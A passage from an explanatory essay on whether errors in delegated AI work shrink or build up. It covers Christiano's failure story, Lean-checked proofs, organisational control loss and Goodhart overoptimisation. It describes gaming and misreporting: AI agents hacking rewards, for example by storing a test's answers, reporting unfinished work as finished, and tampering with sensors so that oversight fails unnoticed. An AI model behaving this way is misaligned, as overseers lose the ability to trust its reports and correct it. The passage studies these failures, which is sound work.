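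Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) describes a much more thorough version of this process. An AI financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, so people start penalising advisers whenever a fraud comes to light, even long afterwards. A factory colludes with its auditors, so people audit the auditors. They install so many cameras that anyone who tampers with one will appear on a hundred others. This works for a long time, and life gets better in every way people can measure. But machines build the new sensors and factories, and people gradually stop understanding them. Eventually the systems for detecting problems fail, and the failure doesn't appear in any report.

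In Christiano's story, alignment is harder, society is more competent and the outcome is worse than he expected. He put the story at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile on each count and did not offer it as his main forecast. He also thought it would be much less frightening if AI progressed slowly, since people would have more time to solve the problems.

### Using AI to repair AI

AI could help people make these repairs. Replying to Christiano's 2019 essay, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that "the intermediate scenarios are unstable", so a society of slowly failing measures would not last long. In his view, people with fairly well aligned AI would immediately use it to build better aligned AI and to undo harm such as the manipulation that comes from maximising clicks on social media. If people had already lost the power to undo such harm, they would go on to lose nearly all control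 over the future. The only lasting mixture Shulman could imagine was one in which AI systems had taken over some countries while other countries kept theirs under control.

A middle outcome, in which the number of errors stays constant, could be unstable. Suppose a company's software contains 100 hidden faults, and its agents fix 30% of the faults in each round of repairs. If every two fixes introduce one new fault, the total falls by 15% a round and roughly halves in four rounds. If every two fixes introduce three new faults, the total rises by 15% a round and doubles in five rounds. The total stays the same only if each fix introduces exactly one new fault.

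Shulman's argument is therefore reassuring only if AI is already on the right side of the line when people start to depend on it. AI safety researcher Rohin Shah was fairly hopeful about this. He somewhat expected people to solve the problem in the first part of Christiano's scenario by default, because they could use capable AI to improve their own reasoning.

Another commenter, SoerenMind, objected that AI that is only somewhat aligned may aim at the wrong thing when people ask it to solve alignment. The plan would most plausibly work if people could check the AI's solutions, but in that case supervising AI would have been relatively easy to begin with.

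Christiano had addressed this point just before Shulman's comment, and he did not reply to the comment directly. He expected that even if people failed to solve alignment fully, they would prevent the most obvious failures for a long time, including AI systems that tamper with sensors. Most ways of tampering pass through stages that leave hints, and a weaker AI could recognise those hints so that training would penalise them. He thought this defence would eventually break down, though quite late. In his 2021 story, powerful AI assistants do a huge amount of alignment work, but he thought there was a reasonable chance that the problem would still be too hard.

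If AI can repair only the faults that leave signs, software could stay partly repaired after all. Suppose a company's agents cannot recognise 20 of the 100 faults in its software. They fix the other 80, but one repair in ten introduces a new fault that they also cannot recognise. The software now has 28 faults, and the agents report none. The company is much better off than when it started, but it has no obvious reason to keep looking, and whatever it builds next will depend on software with those 28 faults.

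### Proofs that a machine can check

Some checks leave no such remainder. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. Torres reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge released the proof only in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check, and at 17 million lines it was too long for any referee to read. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

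An ordinary proof leaves out steps that a trained reader can fill in. A formal proof includes every step, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, as Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). A small program called the kernel then checks the proof. However persuasive the explanation for a step, the kernel accepts it only if it follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results by one of a fixed set of rules. If any step that a theorem depends on fails, the kernel rejects the theorem, so the error cannot enter later work.

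Reliable checking matters a great deal for long proofs. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a check that covered 1,484,729 separate definitions and results. If each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of containing an undetected mistake, the chance that all of them were right would be about 23%. With a kernel that rejects every invalid step, a proof can be any length without becoming less trustworthy.

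A reader can therefore ignore the 17 million lines and needs to trust only the checker, the axioms and the statement of the theorem.

- **The checker.** Lean has had a bug that threatened its soundness, meaning its ability to reject every false proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore ran several checkers, some of which outsiders had written in other programming languages. Two of the checkers come with their own formal proofs that, assuming set theory is sound, they cannot accept a false proof. All of them worked on an inert copy, in case the original files contained malicious code.
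- **The axioms.** Rubinstein confirmed that the result depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had slipped in an extra assumption.
- **The statement.** Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts had vetted carefully. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

On November 25 Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. The theorem statements were identical, so reviewers did not have to work out what had changed. When the checkers were run again, all six kernels accepted the proof. Understanding the proof takes longer than checking it, and Rubinstein's 265-page guide, a working draft from November 22, still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright.

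Formal checking used to be too laborious for most mathematics. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026 Anthropic's AI produced 13 million lines formalising Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own papers. Here more computing power makes checking cheaper, contrary to the basic cost formula in Catalini and colleagues' model.

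People still have to check that the statement means what they think it means. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the blog Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem rules out positive whole-number solutions to *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is at least 3. Buzzard writes a version in Lean that looks right but uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false. Lean accepts it as meaningful but would reject any attempted proof. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of it.

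In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume so. Even when code does state the theorem, the statement can be hard to check. One for the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem about the building blocks of symmetry, relies on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones.

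Most delegated work has no such statement. The bicycle company's manager would want proof that the report is a sound basis for selling cargo bikes in Portugal, but nobody knows how to write that in Lean. A checker could confirm the analyst agent's arithmetic, which was already right, but the false heading on the sales table would enter the proof as an assumption.

Software is a better candidate, because programmers can sometimes state exactly what a program must do. Amazon Web Services uses Lean to verify Cedar, its language for rules about who may access what. Engineers prove security properties of a model of Cedar, then run the model and the real code on the same inputs and compare the results. The proofs cover only the properties someone wrote down, and a customer can still write a rule that lets in the wrong person. Machine checking will probably spread to more kinds of work, but someone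 must first turn the aim of each kind into a precise statement.

### Fewer mistakes and better reviewers

Where proof is impossible, errors can still shrink because models get better. A rough formula is

escaped errors = number of steps × errors per step × share of errors that reviewers miss.

Suppose the bicycle company's agents take 1,000 steps a month and make a mistake in 2% of them, and reviewers miss 20% of the mistakes. Four errors escape each month. If a new generation of models halves both percentages, only one escapes, because the two improvements multiply. Better AI can lower both rates. Newer models score better on DELEGATE-52, a test of long delegated editing tasks, and models can also review one another's work or vote on each step.

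AI has progressed quickly in mathematics. In September 2025, people still had to step in whenever Math Inc.'s AI got stuck formalising the prime number theorem. Anthropic's work on Fermat's Last Theorem came a year later. AI has also become useful for finding faults in proofs written in prose. In November 2026, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without Lean. Torres reports that readers using AI models pointed out problems in it within hours.

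These successes are weaker evidence about ordinary delegated work. Lean rejects mistakes as the model works, so a finished formal proof doesn't show how many wrong steps the model tried first. OpenAI's October papers give limited evidence of what happens without Lean. By Buzzard's account, roughly 400 of them had no Lean code, and by mid-November OpenAI had retracted three of those because of a sign error. That is less than 1%, but it includes only mistakes that somebody found within a few weeks.

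Better models also change how much people delegate. If the bicycle company responds to its more reliable agents by giving them five times as much work, five errors escape review each month instead of the original four, even though each report is safer to rely on. The company may also start delegating harder tasks, on which the agents err more and the reviewers miss more. Better review helps less if the reviewers share the other agents' blind spots, a problem Catalini and colleagues raise about AI checkers.

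### Where the two views make different predictions

Under both views, routine reviews will find fewer mistakes in AI work over time, so a falling count of reported errors cannot show which view is right. A deeper audit could. For example, the bicycle company could take ten accepted reports from each year and pay an expert to open every source and rebuild every forecast. The expert would find fewer errors in each year's reports if errors are shrinking, but as many as before, or more, if they are building up unnoticed.

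If today's errors are a temporary fault of a young technology, as the optimistic view holds, then work that is hard to check, such as strategic advice, should also become more reliable, perhaps with a delay. Christiano's argument is compatible with correct proofs and working code, because people can measure both, but it gives much less reason to expect better strategic advice.

On the optimistic view, once developers have stopped a model from reporting unfinished work as finished, the problem should stay fixed or nearly so. Christiano's argument suggests instead that it will return in a form that reviewers find harder to recognise. The optimistic view also implies that a better agent should sometimes question the work it receives from another agent. The analyst agent, for example, would ask whether 12,000 electric cargo bikes is a plausible figure for Portugal, and would not pass the error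 on.

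## The view that the division of work and its rewards decide the outcome

A better analyst agent might question the sales figure it receives, but nobody at the bicycle company asked it to, and the manager would approve the report either way. A third view is that arrangements like these mostly decide the outcome. On this view, work drifts from its purpose when it passes through many workers and when rewards cover only part of the job, whether the workers are human or artificial. Much of the theory comes from economists who wrote about companies long before anyone could delegate work to AI.

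### Losing control one level at a time

In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, Williamson (1967) tried to explain why companies don't grow without limit. He drew on experiments in which the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people pass a story or a drawing down a line. In one, eighteen people each copied the previous person's drawing, and an owl turned into a recognisable cat. People in these chains could be quite satisfied that they had passed on everything important. Companies rely on similar chains to carry facts up to the people who decide and instructions back down.

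Williamson defined control, *a*, as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. If every level loses the same share and nothing restores it, then with *n* levels below the top,

control at the bottom = *a*ⁿ.

When *a* is 0.9, people at each level carry out 90% of what the level above wanted. Control falls from 0.90 at the first level to 0.81, 0.73, 0.66 and 0.59 at the fifth, so the people at the bottom carry out little more than half of what those at the top intended. Williamson expected some loss even when everyone shares the same objectives, and more when they don't.

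Williamson's limit on a company's size comes from comparing this loss with the cost of labour. Suppose each worker would produce €100 of useful work a day under perfect control and costs €70 a day, including a share of the managers' pay. The company makes money with two levels below the top, when useful output is €81 per worker, but loses money with four, when it is €66. If an agent does the same work for €10, the company can cover its costs with as many as 21 levels, though only 11% of the intention then survives. Cheap AI labour is therefore a reason to expect longer chains, in which more of the work misses its purpose.

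The formula leaves out correction from above. Williamson assumed that nothing systematically makes up for the losses. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) defend this assumption in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, arguing that an instruction garbled at one level is unlikely to become correct again at the next. They reject an earlier model in which monitoring reduces the errors because, they say, a copy can't be more faithful than its original. That is true only if nobody has anything but the copy. An agent can check a figure against another source, and a manager who reads a draft can send it back. If review at each level recovers half of what that level loses, *a* rises from 0.9 to 0.95 and control at the fifth level from 0.59 to 0.77. A company can also attach the manager's original request, word for word, to every hand-off, so that each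 agent works from the same text, though it may still misread it.

Cutting levels gives each manager more people to supervise, so a flatter company does not always have more control. With ten people per manager, a hundred workers need two levels below the top, and control is 0.81. With five per manager, they need three levels, and control is 0.73. But managers with fewer subordinates can give each of them more attention. If that raises *a* to 0.95, control in the taller company rises to 0.86, higher than in the flatter one. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* (1984) used simulations of 3 to 11 levels to compare other remedies, namely mentoring, dual hierarchies and closer ties between superiors and subordinates.

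The formula also treats the lost fraction as useless, though misdirected work can do harm, and it leaves out time. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn tried to add time with a simulation in which a boss gives orders based on what she knows and asks a worker for the information she expects to need next. A little noise distorts every message. If her understanding of the work is slightly wrong, she asks worse questions and gets less useful answers. In eight of ten runs, each 100 decision periods long, control suddenly collapsed and never recovered. The other two runs collapsed later.

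This is drift in the full sense, because early errors make later ones bigger, but it depends on a single modelling choice. When the quality of the answers fell in proportion to the quality of the questions, control varied but did not collapse. It collapsed only after van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn made the answers get worse faster than the questions. They based this choice on Bartlett's finding that people distort a message more when it makes less sense to them, and they say that the model proves nothing. More detailed models of chains, in which some errors die out along the way, need measurements from real agents.

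### When a reward covers only part of the job

Williamson's workers lose some of the message, whereas the workers in Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) fully understand the job but respond to pay. The paper's main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would spend more time on the basic skills in the tests and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

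A simple version of the model shows when they would be right. Suppose a human analyst at the bicycle company divides the week between producing forecasts, which the company counts, and checking figures, which it can't see. An extra hour of forecasting is worth *b*₁ to the company and an extra hour of checking is worth *b*₂. Each extra hour of forecasting takes *k* hours away from checking. The net value of an extra hour of forecasting is therefore *b*₁ − *k* × *b*₂. The analyst will keep adding hours as long as the reward makes up for the effort, so the company does best if the reward matches that net value:

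best reward = *b*₁ − *k* × *b*₂.

If an hour of forecasting is worth €50 and an hour of checking €80, and the two don't compete (*k* = 0), the company should pay a bonus of €50 an hour for forecasting. If each hour of forecasting displaces half an hour of checking, the best bonus drops to €10. If it displaces a full hour, the formula gives −€30, and the company should pay no bonus. In the full model, the best reward is smaller when the measure is noisy and the worker dislikes risk.

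A fixed wage can be the best contract even when a company can measure part of the job well. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a building contractor whose care and attention are essential but impossible to measure. Any bonus for finishing on time would lead the contractor to put all their effort into speed. The proof assumes that people will do some work without a bonus, because they don't mind working up to a point.

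Some evidence from human companies fits this view. In the electronics industry, the difficulty of measuring each person's sales best predicted whether a firm employed its own salespeople or used independent representatives. In fast food, franchisees keep at least 90% of sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically have no explicit incentive pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that franchisees can be given a strong reward for sales because they also own the restaurant's long-term value and so won't neglect it.

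They also derive two rules for dividing up work. Each task should have one person responsible for it, and the tasks that are easiest to measure should go to different people from those that are hardest to measure. The company can then reward the first group strongly without pulling effort away from the second group's work. This doesn't help when one worker has to do both kinds of task at once, as in writing, where a person can always go faster by taking less care.

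### A score that leaves something out

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt the multitask model to AI. They prove that an agent trained on an incomplete score puts too little effort into the qualities that the score omits. The proof starts from four assumptions:

1. Good work has at least two separate qualities.
2. The evaluation covers fewer qualities than the work has.
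3. The agent's behaviour responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent has a limited amount of effort to spend.

It also needs diminishing returns to effort, and it needs the agent to behave as if it were maximising a weighted sum of the qualities. The weights are

- for a quality in the score, *λ* × *r* + (1 − *λ*) × *w*
- for an omitted quality, (1 − *λ*) × *w*.

Here *w* is how much the quality really matters, *r* is how much the score rewards it, and *λ* (lambda) is the "alignment gap", or how much the score, rather than the real aim, drives the agent. Qualities the score omits always have the lowest weight relative to their real importance, so the agent shifts effort away from them.

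Suppose a report's readability and accuracy matter equally, the score covers only readability, and *w* and *r* are both 1. If *λ* is 0.5, the weights are 1 for readability and 0.5 for accuracy. If quality also rises with the square root of effort, the agent spends 80% of its effort on readability and 20% on accuracy, when an equal split would be best. The report is then worth about 5% less than it could be. With *λ* at 0.9, the agent spends 99% of its effort on readability, and the loss is about 23%. The theorem guarantees some loss, but it could be small.

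The comparison is also with the best use of the same budget, not with earlier models. If the agent in the first case had four times as much effort available, it would put more into accuracy than an ideal agent with the original budget. An omitted quality can therefore improve from one generation of models to the next even though each generation gives it too little of its effort.

Wang and Huang argue that using a single overall score doesn't solve the problem, because it reduces every quality to one number. This seems wrong, because if that number rose equally with readability and accuracy, the agent in the example would split its effort equally between them and nothing would be lost. The proof covers only qualities that have no effect on the score, however many numbers the score contains.

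A fifth assumption is that every tool adds a quality that someone could check, and that every interacting pair of tools adds another, since one tool's output can be the wrong input for the other. If all pairs interact, 10 tools give 55 qualities and 40 tools give 820. An evaluator with five checks per tool covers 50 of the 55 qualities with 10 tools, but only 200 of the 820 (24%) with 40.

Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking grows without bound as agents get more tools. Their assumptions do imply that the score covers a shrinking share of the qualities that matter, but not that the harm keeps growing. In their formula, the agent divides effort among the omitted qualities in proportion to their real importance, so a score that covers very few qualities causes little distortion. If all the qualities matter equally and the other values stay as in the first example, the loss peaks at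 about 6% when the score covers a third of them, then shrinks towards zero as coverage falls further. The harm could keep growing if the few remaining measures carried larger rewards, or if agents had bad habits in unscored work, which the model rules out.

### Do these models fit AI workers?

AI agents have limited compute and habits that come from training rewards, though they have no private interest in leisure and don't demand extra pay for taking risks. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) describes teams of research agents in terms an economist would recognise. Each task has a hard budget, in tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), money, time or tool calls. An evaluator supplies the proxy score. The designer decides which agents exist, which others each may message and which tools each may use. Like a teacher with limited hours,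 an agent that spends its tokens polishing a summary has fewer left for opening sources.

Williamson's model applies to AI agents most easily because it doesn't require self-interest. The multitask model applies with two changes. First, the bicycle company can't pay an agent a bonus. Its approval shapes behaviour only if the company uses approvals to choose between agents or a developer trains on them, so the company mostly doesn't control the strongest rewards. Second, a teacher on a fixed wage still knows how to teach, but an AI model gets much of its skill from the rewards in training. Weakening all those rewards would probably make models less capable as well as less distorted.

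The economists' reason for giving each task a single owner applies poorly to AI agents. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, sharing a task is wasteful because the employer has to compensate two people for the risk of a bad result, but agents need no such compensation. Diffusion of responsibility, where each member of a team leaves to the others a problem they would have dealt with alone, is a better reason if experiments find it in teams of agents.

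### Companies that counted tokens

An example with human workers comes from 2026, when several technology companies wanted their staff to become more productive by using AI. The number of tokens each person used was an easy proxy.

A Meta employee built a leaderboard that tracked the token use of more than 85,000 colleagues and gave out titles such as "Token Legend". Usage passed 60 trillion tokens in 30 days (Munis, 2026, *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*), and some people ran agents for hours to raise their totals. The top user's tokens alone could have cost the company more than $1.4 million. The employee took the leaderboard down two days after news of it broke.

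Amazon employees built a similar ranking called KiroRank, and some of their colleagues set agents to work on pointless tasks to climb it. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Amazon had told staff token counts would not affect performance reviews, but that several worried managers looked at them anyway. One employee told 404 Media they had cheated after management complained about too little AI use. An engineer at another company said in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* that the point was to avoid being seen using too few tokens. Evidently a count can become a target without an official reward if people think their managers are watching it.

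Amazon shut KiroRank on May 29, according to a later report in Fortune (2026). The official reason was that it had done its job of encouraging people to use AI, but employees suspected that the real reasons were cheating and cost. A senior vice president told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI," according to The Decoder. HCAMag's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'* describes the replacement, "normalised deployments", which tracks engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code. Amazon also has a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week. In October, Amazon warned in new engineering guidelines that using more tokens is not the same as delivering more value (Tom's Hardware, *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*).

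Other companies went from encouraging AI use to limiting it. By June, Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping employees' use, according to Constantin (2026) in *Tokenminimizing*. Uber's limit was $1,500 a month per employee (Landymore, *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*, 2026). ABC News reported in *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026) that companies were cutting back because costs had risen without a similar rise in productivity.

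Lopopolo (2026), in *A 50-year-old economics law*, explains the episode with Holmstrom and Milgrom's model: rewarding token use takes attention away from the better products and fewer errors that the tokens were supposed to bring. Lopopolo also cites a study of more than 100,000 developers in which coding agents increased lines of code by 741% but software releases by only 20%. The gap shows that lines of code are a poor measure of output, but it could have arisen without developers gaming the measure.

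The accounts of gaming come mostly from a few employees talking to reporters, and they don't show how much of the usage was waste. The companies also changed course within months, which broadly fits the optimistic view. But this failure was unusually easy to notice because the companies were billed for every wasted token. If a company ranked employees by the number of AI-written reports they finished, and the employees stopped checking sources, no bill would show the lapse.

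### What the view recommends

On this view, the bicycle company should rearrange the work before it pays for a better model. One agent could collect the figures, make the forecast and write the report, so that no table is passed on without its context. If the company keeps three agents, it could make one of them, or a person, responsible for whether the forecast is sound. It could also stop choosing agents by how often managers approve their reports, which would make approval less of a target, and judge the reports on accuracy as well as readability.

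Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, adds that people can keep measures secret, vary them at random or choose them after the work is done. Each makes gaming harder, but hidden measures can seem unfair and give workers less guidance. Fairness is less of a worry with today's AI agents than with academics seeking tenure.

For example, the manager could open five of a report's 40 sources, picked at random once the report is finished. If an agent has attached false sources to ten of the 40 figures, this check has about a 78% chance of finding at least one. If only one source is wrong, the chance is one in eight. Random checks are much better at detecting repeated errors than a single mistake such as the mislabelled table.

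The recommendations can also conflict. Separating easily measured work from the rest, as Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest, creates more hand-offs, and each one is a loss in Williamson's model. Merging three agents into one removes hand-offs, but also the chance that a second agent will question the first one's figures.

Experiments could count against this view. Researchers could test the same models under several arrangements, then test several generations of models under the same arrangement. If newer models made far fewer errors under every arrangement, and rearranging them changed little, the optimistic view would be closer to the truth. If long chains of agents preserved the original intention as well as short ones, that would undermine Williamson's part of the argument. Wang and Huang suggest giving one model more and more tools to see whether the qualities that nobody scores get worse.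 If errors built up just as quickly in teams with few levels, clear owners and loosely used measures, poor organisation could not be the main cause, and Christiano's explanation would look stronger.

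## Does the gap between measure and aim widen as AI gets better?

A more capable AI system can search harder for outputs that score well, which tends to widen the gap between measure and aim. But it may also do or judge the work better, which tends to narrow the gap. A widening gap is a mild problem if the work improves but its score improves faster, because people then overrate good work. The problem is serious if the score keeps rising while the work gets worse.

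### Picking the best of a hundred

The mild case arises with the simplest kind of proxy. For example, the bicycle company's agents might write many versions of the cargo-bike report, and the manager might keep the one a reviewer scores highest. In this example, each score equals the report's real quality plus an independent error, and both quality and error follow bell curves with the same spread.

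Because the two variances add, the standard deviation of the scores is √2 times that of quality. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning report scores about 2.51 × √2 ≈ 3.55 standard deviations of quality above average. By the formula for regressional Goodhart, half of this comes from higher quality and half from lucky error.

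| Reports to choose from | Winner's score | Winner's real quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

The manager overrates the winner by 1.09 when choosing from 10 reports and by 2.72 when choosing from 10,000, so searching harder widens the gap. However, the winner's true quality also rises. With this kind of error, extra search may waste money, but on average it doesn't make the chosen report worse.

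A better reviewer can help as much as a search through many more reports. If the reviewer's errors are half as large, 80% of the winner's score reflects real quality, and the top-scoring report out of 100 has a real quality of 2.24. With the original reviewer, the manager would need almost 1,000 reports to do as well.

### When one huge error wins

Some errors don't follow a bell curve. Suppose an agent has to make a program run faster, and the proxy is the measured speed. Honest work might make the program three times as fast, while storing the test's answers in advance might make it look a thousand times as fast. If even a few attempts do this, one of them will get the highest measured speed.

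Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the expected quality of selected outputs can fall back to the average as the score required for selection rises. This happens when the error in the score is heavy-tailed and independent of quality, and very high quality is sufficiently rare by comparison. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of an error larger than *x* shrinks more slowly than e^(−*tx*) for every positive *t*.

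For example, let quality follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and let the chance of an error of at least *x* be 1/*x*². One report in 100 then has an error of 10 or more, while fewer than one in 10²³ has a quality that high, so a report that scores 10 almost certainly does so because of a large error. Reports that score at least 10 are on average only about 0.2 standard deviations better than the average report, and raising the bar to 100 cuts that to 0.02.

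The penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point in training doesn't rule this out. Developers measure the distance by the KL divergence. If *Q* gives the original model's probability for each output and *P* the trained model's, this is

KL = sum over all outputs of *P* × log(*P* / *Q*).

KL divergence is zero when training has changed nothing. With the heavy-tailed error above, a model could behave normally 999 times in 1,000 and produce an output with an error of at least a million the other time. Its average score would rise by about 2,000, but its KL divergence would be only about 0.02. The penalty would be small because the model so rarely behaves differently. By comparison, picking the best of 100 outputs gives a KL divergence of 3.6.

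If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, Kwa and colleagues prove that real quality can rise without limit as developers relax the penalty. In their tests of real reward models, the scores that one reward model gave to 16,000 ordinary outputs roughly followed a bell curve. A targeted search for unusually high scores found little to exploit. A model that produced the search's best result 1% of the time would have raised its average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13.

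This is reassuring about the two fairly small reward models in the study, but less so about agents that can edit files and tests, since their tricks can produce much larger errors. Kwa and colleagues also point out that their positive result requires errors to be independent of quality, which is probably not the case in practice.

### Curves that rise and then fall

The best-known measurements of proxy optimisation come from 2022 and used GPT-3-generation models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a large "gold" reward model stood in for human judges. The researchers trained smaller reward models to predict its choices and used them as proxies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

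They used two kinds of optimisation. Best-of-*n* selection generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, as the manager did with the reports. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the real gain *R* followed these curves:

best-of-*n*: *R* = *d* × (*α* − *β* × *d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d* × (*α* − *β* × log *d*).

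Here *α* (alpha) describes how quickly optimisation improves the answers at first, and *β* (beta) describes how strongly overoptimisation worsens them. Both depend on the proxy and the method.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-*n*, the slope is *α* − 2*βd*, so the peak is at *d* = *α* / (2*β*). For reinforcement learning, the slope is *α* − *β* log *d* − *β*, so the peak is at *d* = e^(*α*/*β* − 1). The whole gain is gone at twice the peak distance with best-of-*n* and at about 2.7 times the peak distance with reinforcement learning.

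If *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.25, best-of-*n* peaks at *d* = 2. Its KL divergence equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so the peak comes at about 150 answers. The gain would return to zero only at about 24 million answers. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

If the proxy's errors had followed a simple bell curve, as in the first example, real quality would never have fallen. The paper attributes the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces answers unlike any the proxy was trained on.

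One of the experiments compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The larger model gave better answers from the start and gained less from optimisation. But both peaked at nearly the same distance, and the proxy scores overstated the quality of both by almost the same amount. Larger reward models, by contrast, had a smaller *β*. In this experiment, using a better language model barely changed the gap, while using a better reward model narrowed it. The comparison covered only two sizes of language model, and neither could deliberately manipulate the reward model.

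Later work has changed the picture in two ways. One concerns how much people can gain from a given amount of feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model

real gain ≤ *σ* × √(2 × min(*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*))).

*K* is the KL divergence that the developers allow, *M* is the number of comparisons in the feedback data, *p* is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given request, and *σ* (sigma) is the standard deviation of quality. Intuitively, the limit arises because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers and give no information about any others. At most, someone can use them to pick the best of those answers, and the best of *N* draws from a bell curve improves only with the square root of log *N*.

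With 300,000 comparisons and a *p* of 1%, for example, increasing the KL divergence beyond 8.7 cannot raise the limit further. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it by just 12%. Aouad and colleagues tested the law's general shape with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and found that it explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Developers who use more computing power to optimise against the same feedback will therefore reach a point where they gain nothing and risk a decline.

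The other change is that a rise followed by a fall in real quality now looks like only one of several possible patterns. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) summarises work by Khalaf and colleagues in which real quality may also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. For instance, a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount is inaccurate but harmless, because it still ranks the answers correctly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that, however small a departure from the true goal is allowed, some proxy within that limit leads to catastrophe. But the proof uses an artificial proxy, and according to the paper, most natural proxies that stay close to the goal are probably well behaved.

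### Qualities that the measure leaves out

A proxy can also fail because it covers only some of the things people care about. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world with several valuable attributes and limited resources, so increasing one attribute eventually means reducing another. A person tells a robot to maximise a proxy that omits some of these attributes. In their first theorem, they prove that if the robot's optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were any higher, the robot could take resources from it to raise the proxy.

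One example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to no more than 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality.

Say the site starts with 2 each for revenue and engagement and 6 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 16. At first the robot uses spare resources, and the total rises. Then it has to take resources from the omitted attributes, diversity and well-being. If it cuts them equally, the total peaks at 20, when all four are at 5. But the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, so it is at 10 and can still rise. The robot continues until those two are about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero. The total is then 14.1, less than at the start.

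Their second theorem gives a condition under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. For any chosen level of value, the set of physically possible states at least that good must be compact. This roughly means that nobody can keep making one attribute worse for ever and stay above that level by improving the others. If the condition holds, and an attribute omitted from the proxy can fall low enough, optimising the proxy eventually pushes total value below any chosen level.

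Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the harm depends on how far the omitted attributes can fall. In one example, value is the sum of happiness, *x*, and beauty, *y*. Neither can be negative, and limited resources keep 2^*x* + 2^*y* at or below 20. Maximising happiness alone leads to *x* = 4.25 and *y* = 0, which is worse than a starting point of 3 each but slightly better than a starting point of 2 each. The condition is too strong because it rules out any account of value that limits how bad things can get, though proxies can clearly do harm there too.

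Neth proposes a simpler condition, called Actual Balance. It holds if an attribute that the proxy omits is above its minimum today, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum would be worse than today. When the condition holds, maximising the proxy eventually makes things worse than doing nothing. The bicycle company probably meets this condition if its proxy is readability. Its reports are now fairly accurate, and no amount of readability would make up for getting all the figures wrong.

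These theorems describe the end of the process but not how soon it comes. They also assume that the agent cares only about the proxy. In Wang and Huang's model, by contrast, an agent that responds partly to the real aim keeps putting some effort into the qualities the proxy omits, which limits the damage. A more capable agent could reach the bad end state sooner, but it could also better understand what people left out of the proxy. Which effect is stronger depends on whether training makes the agent act on that understanding.

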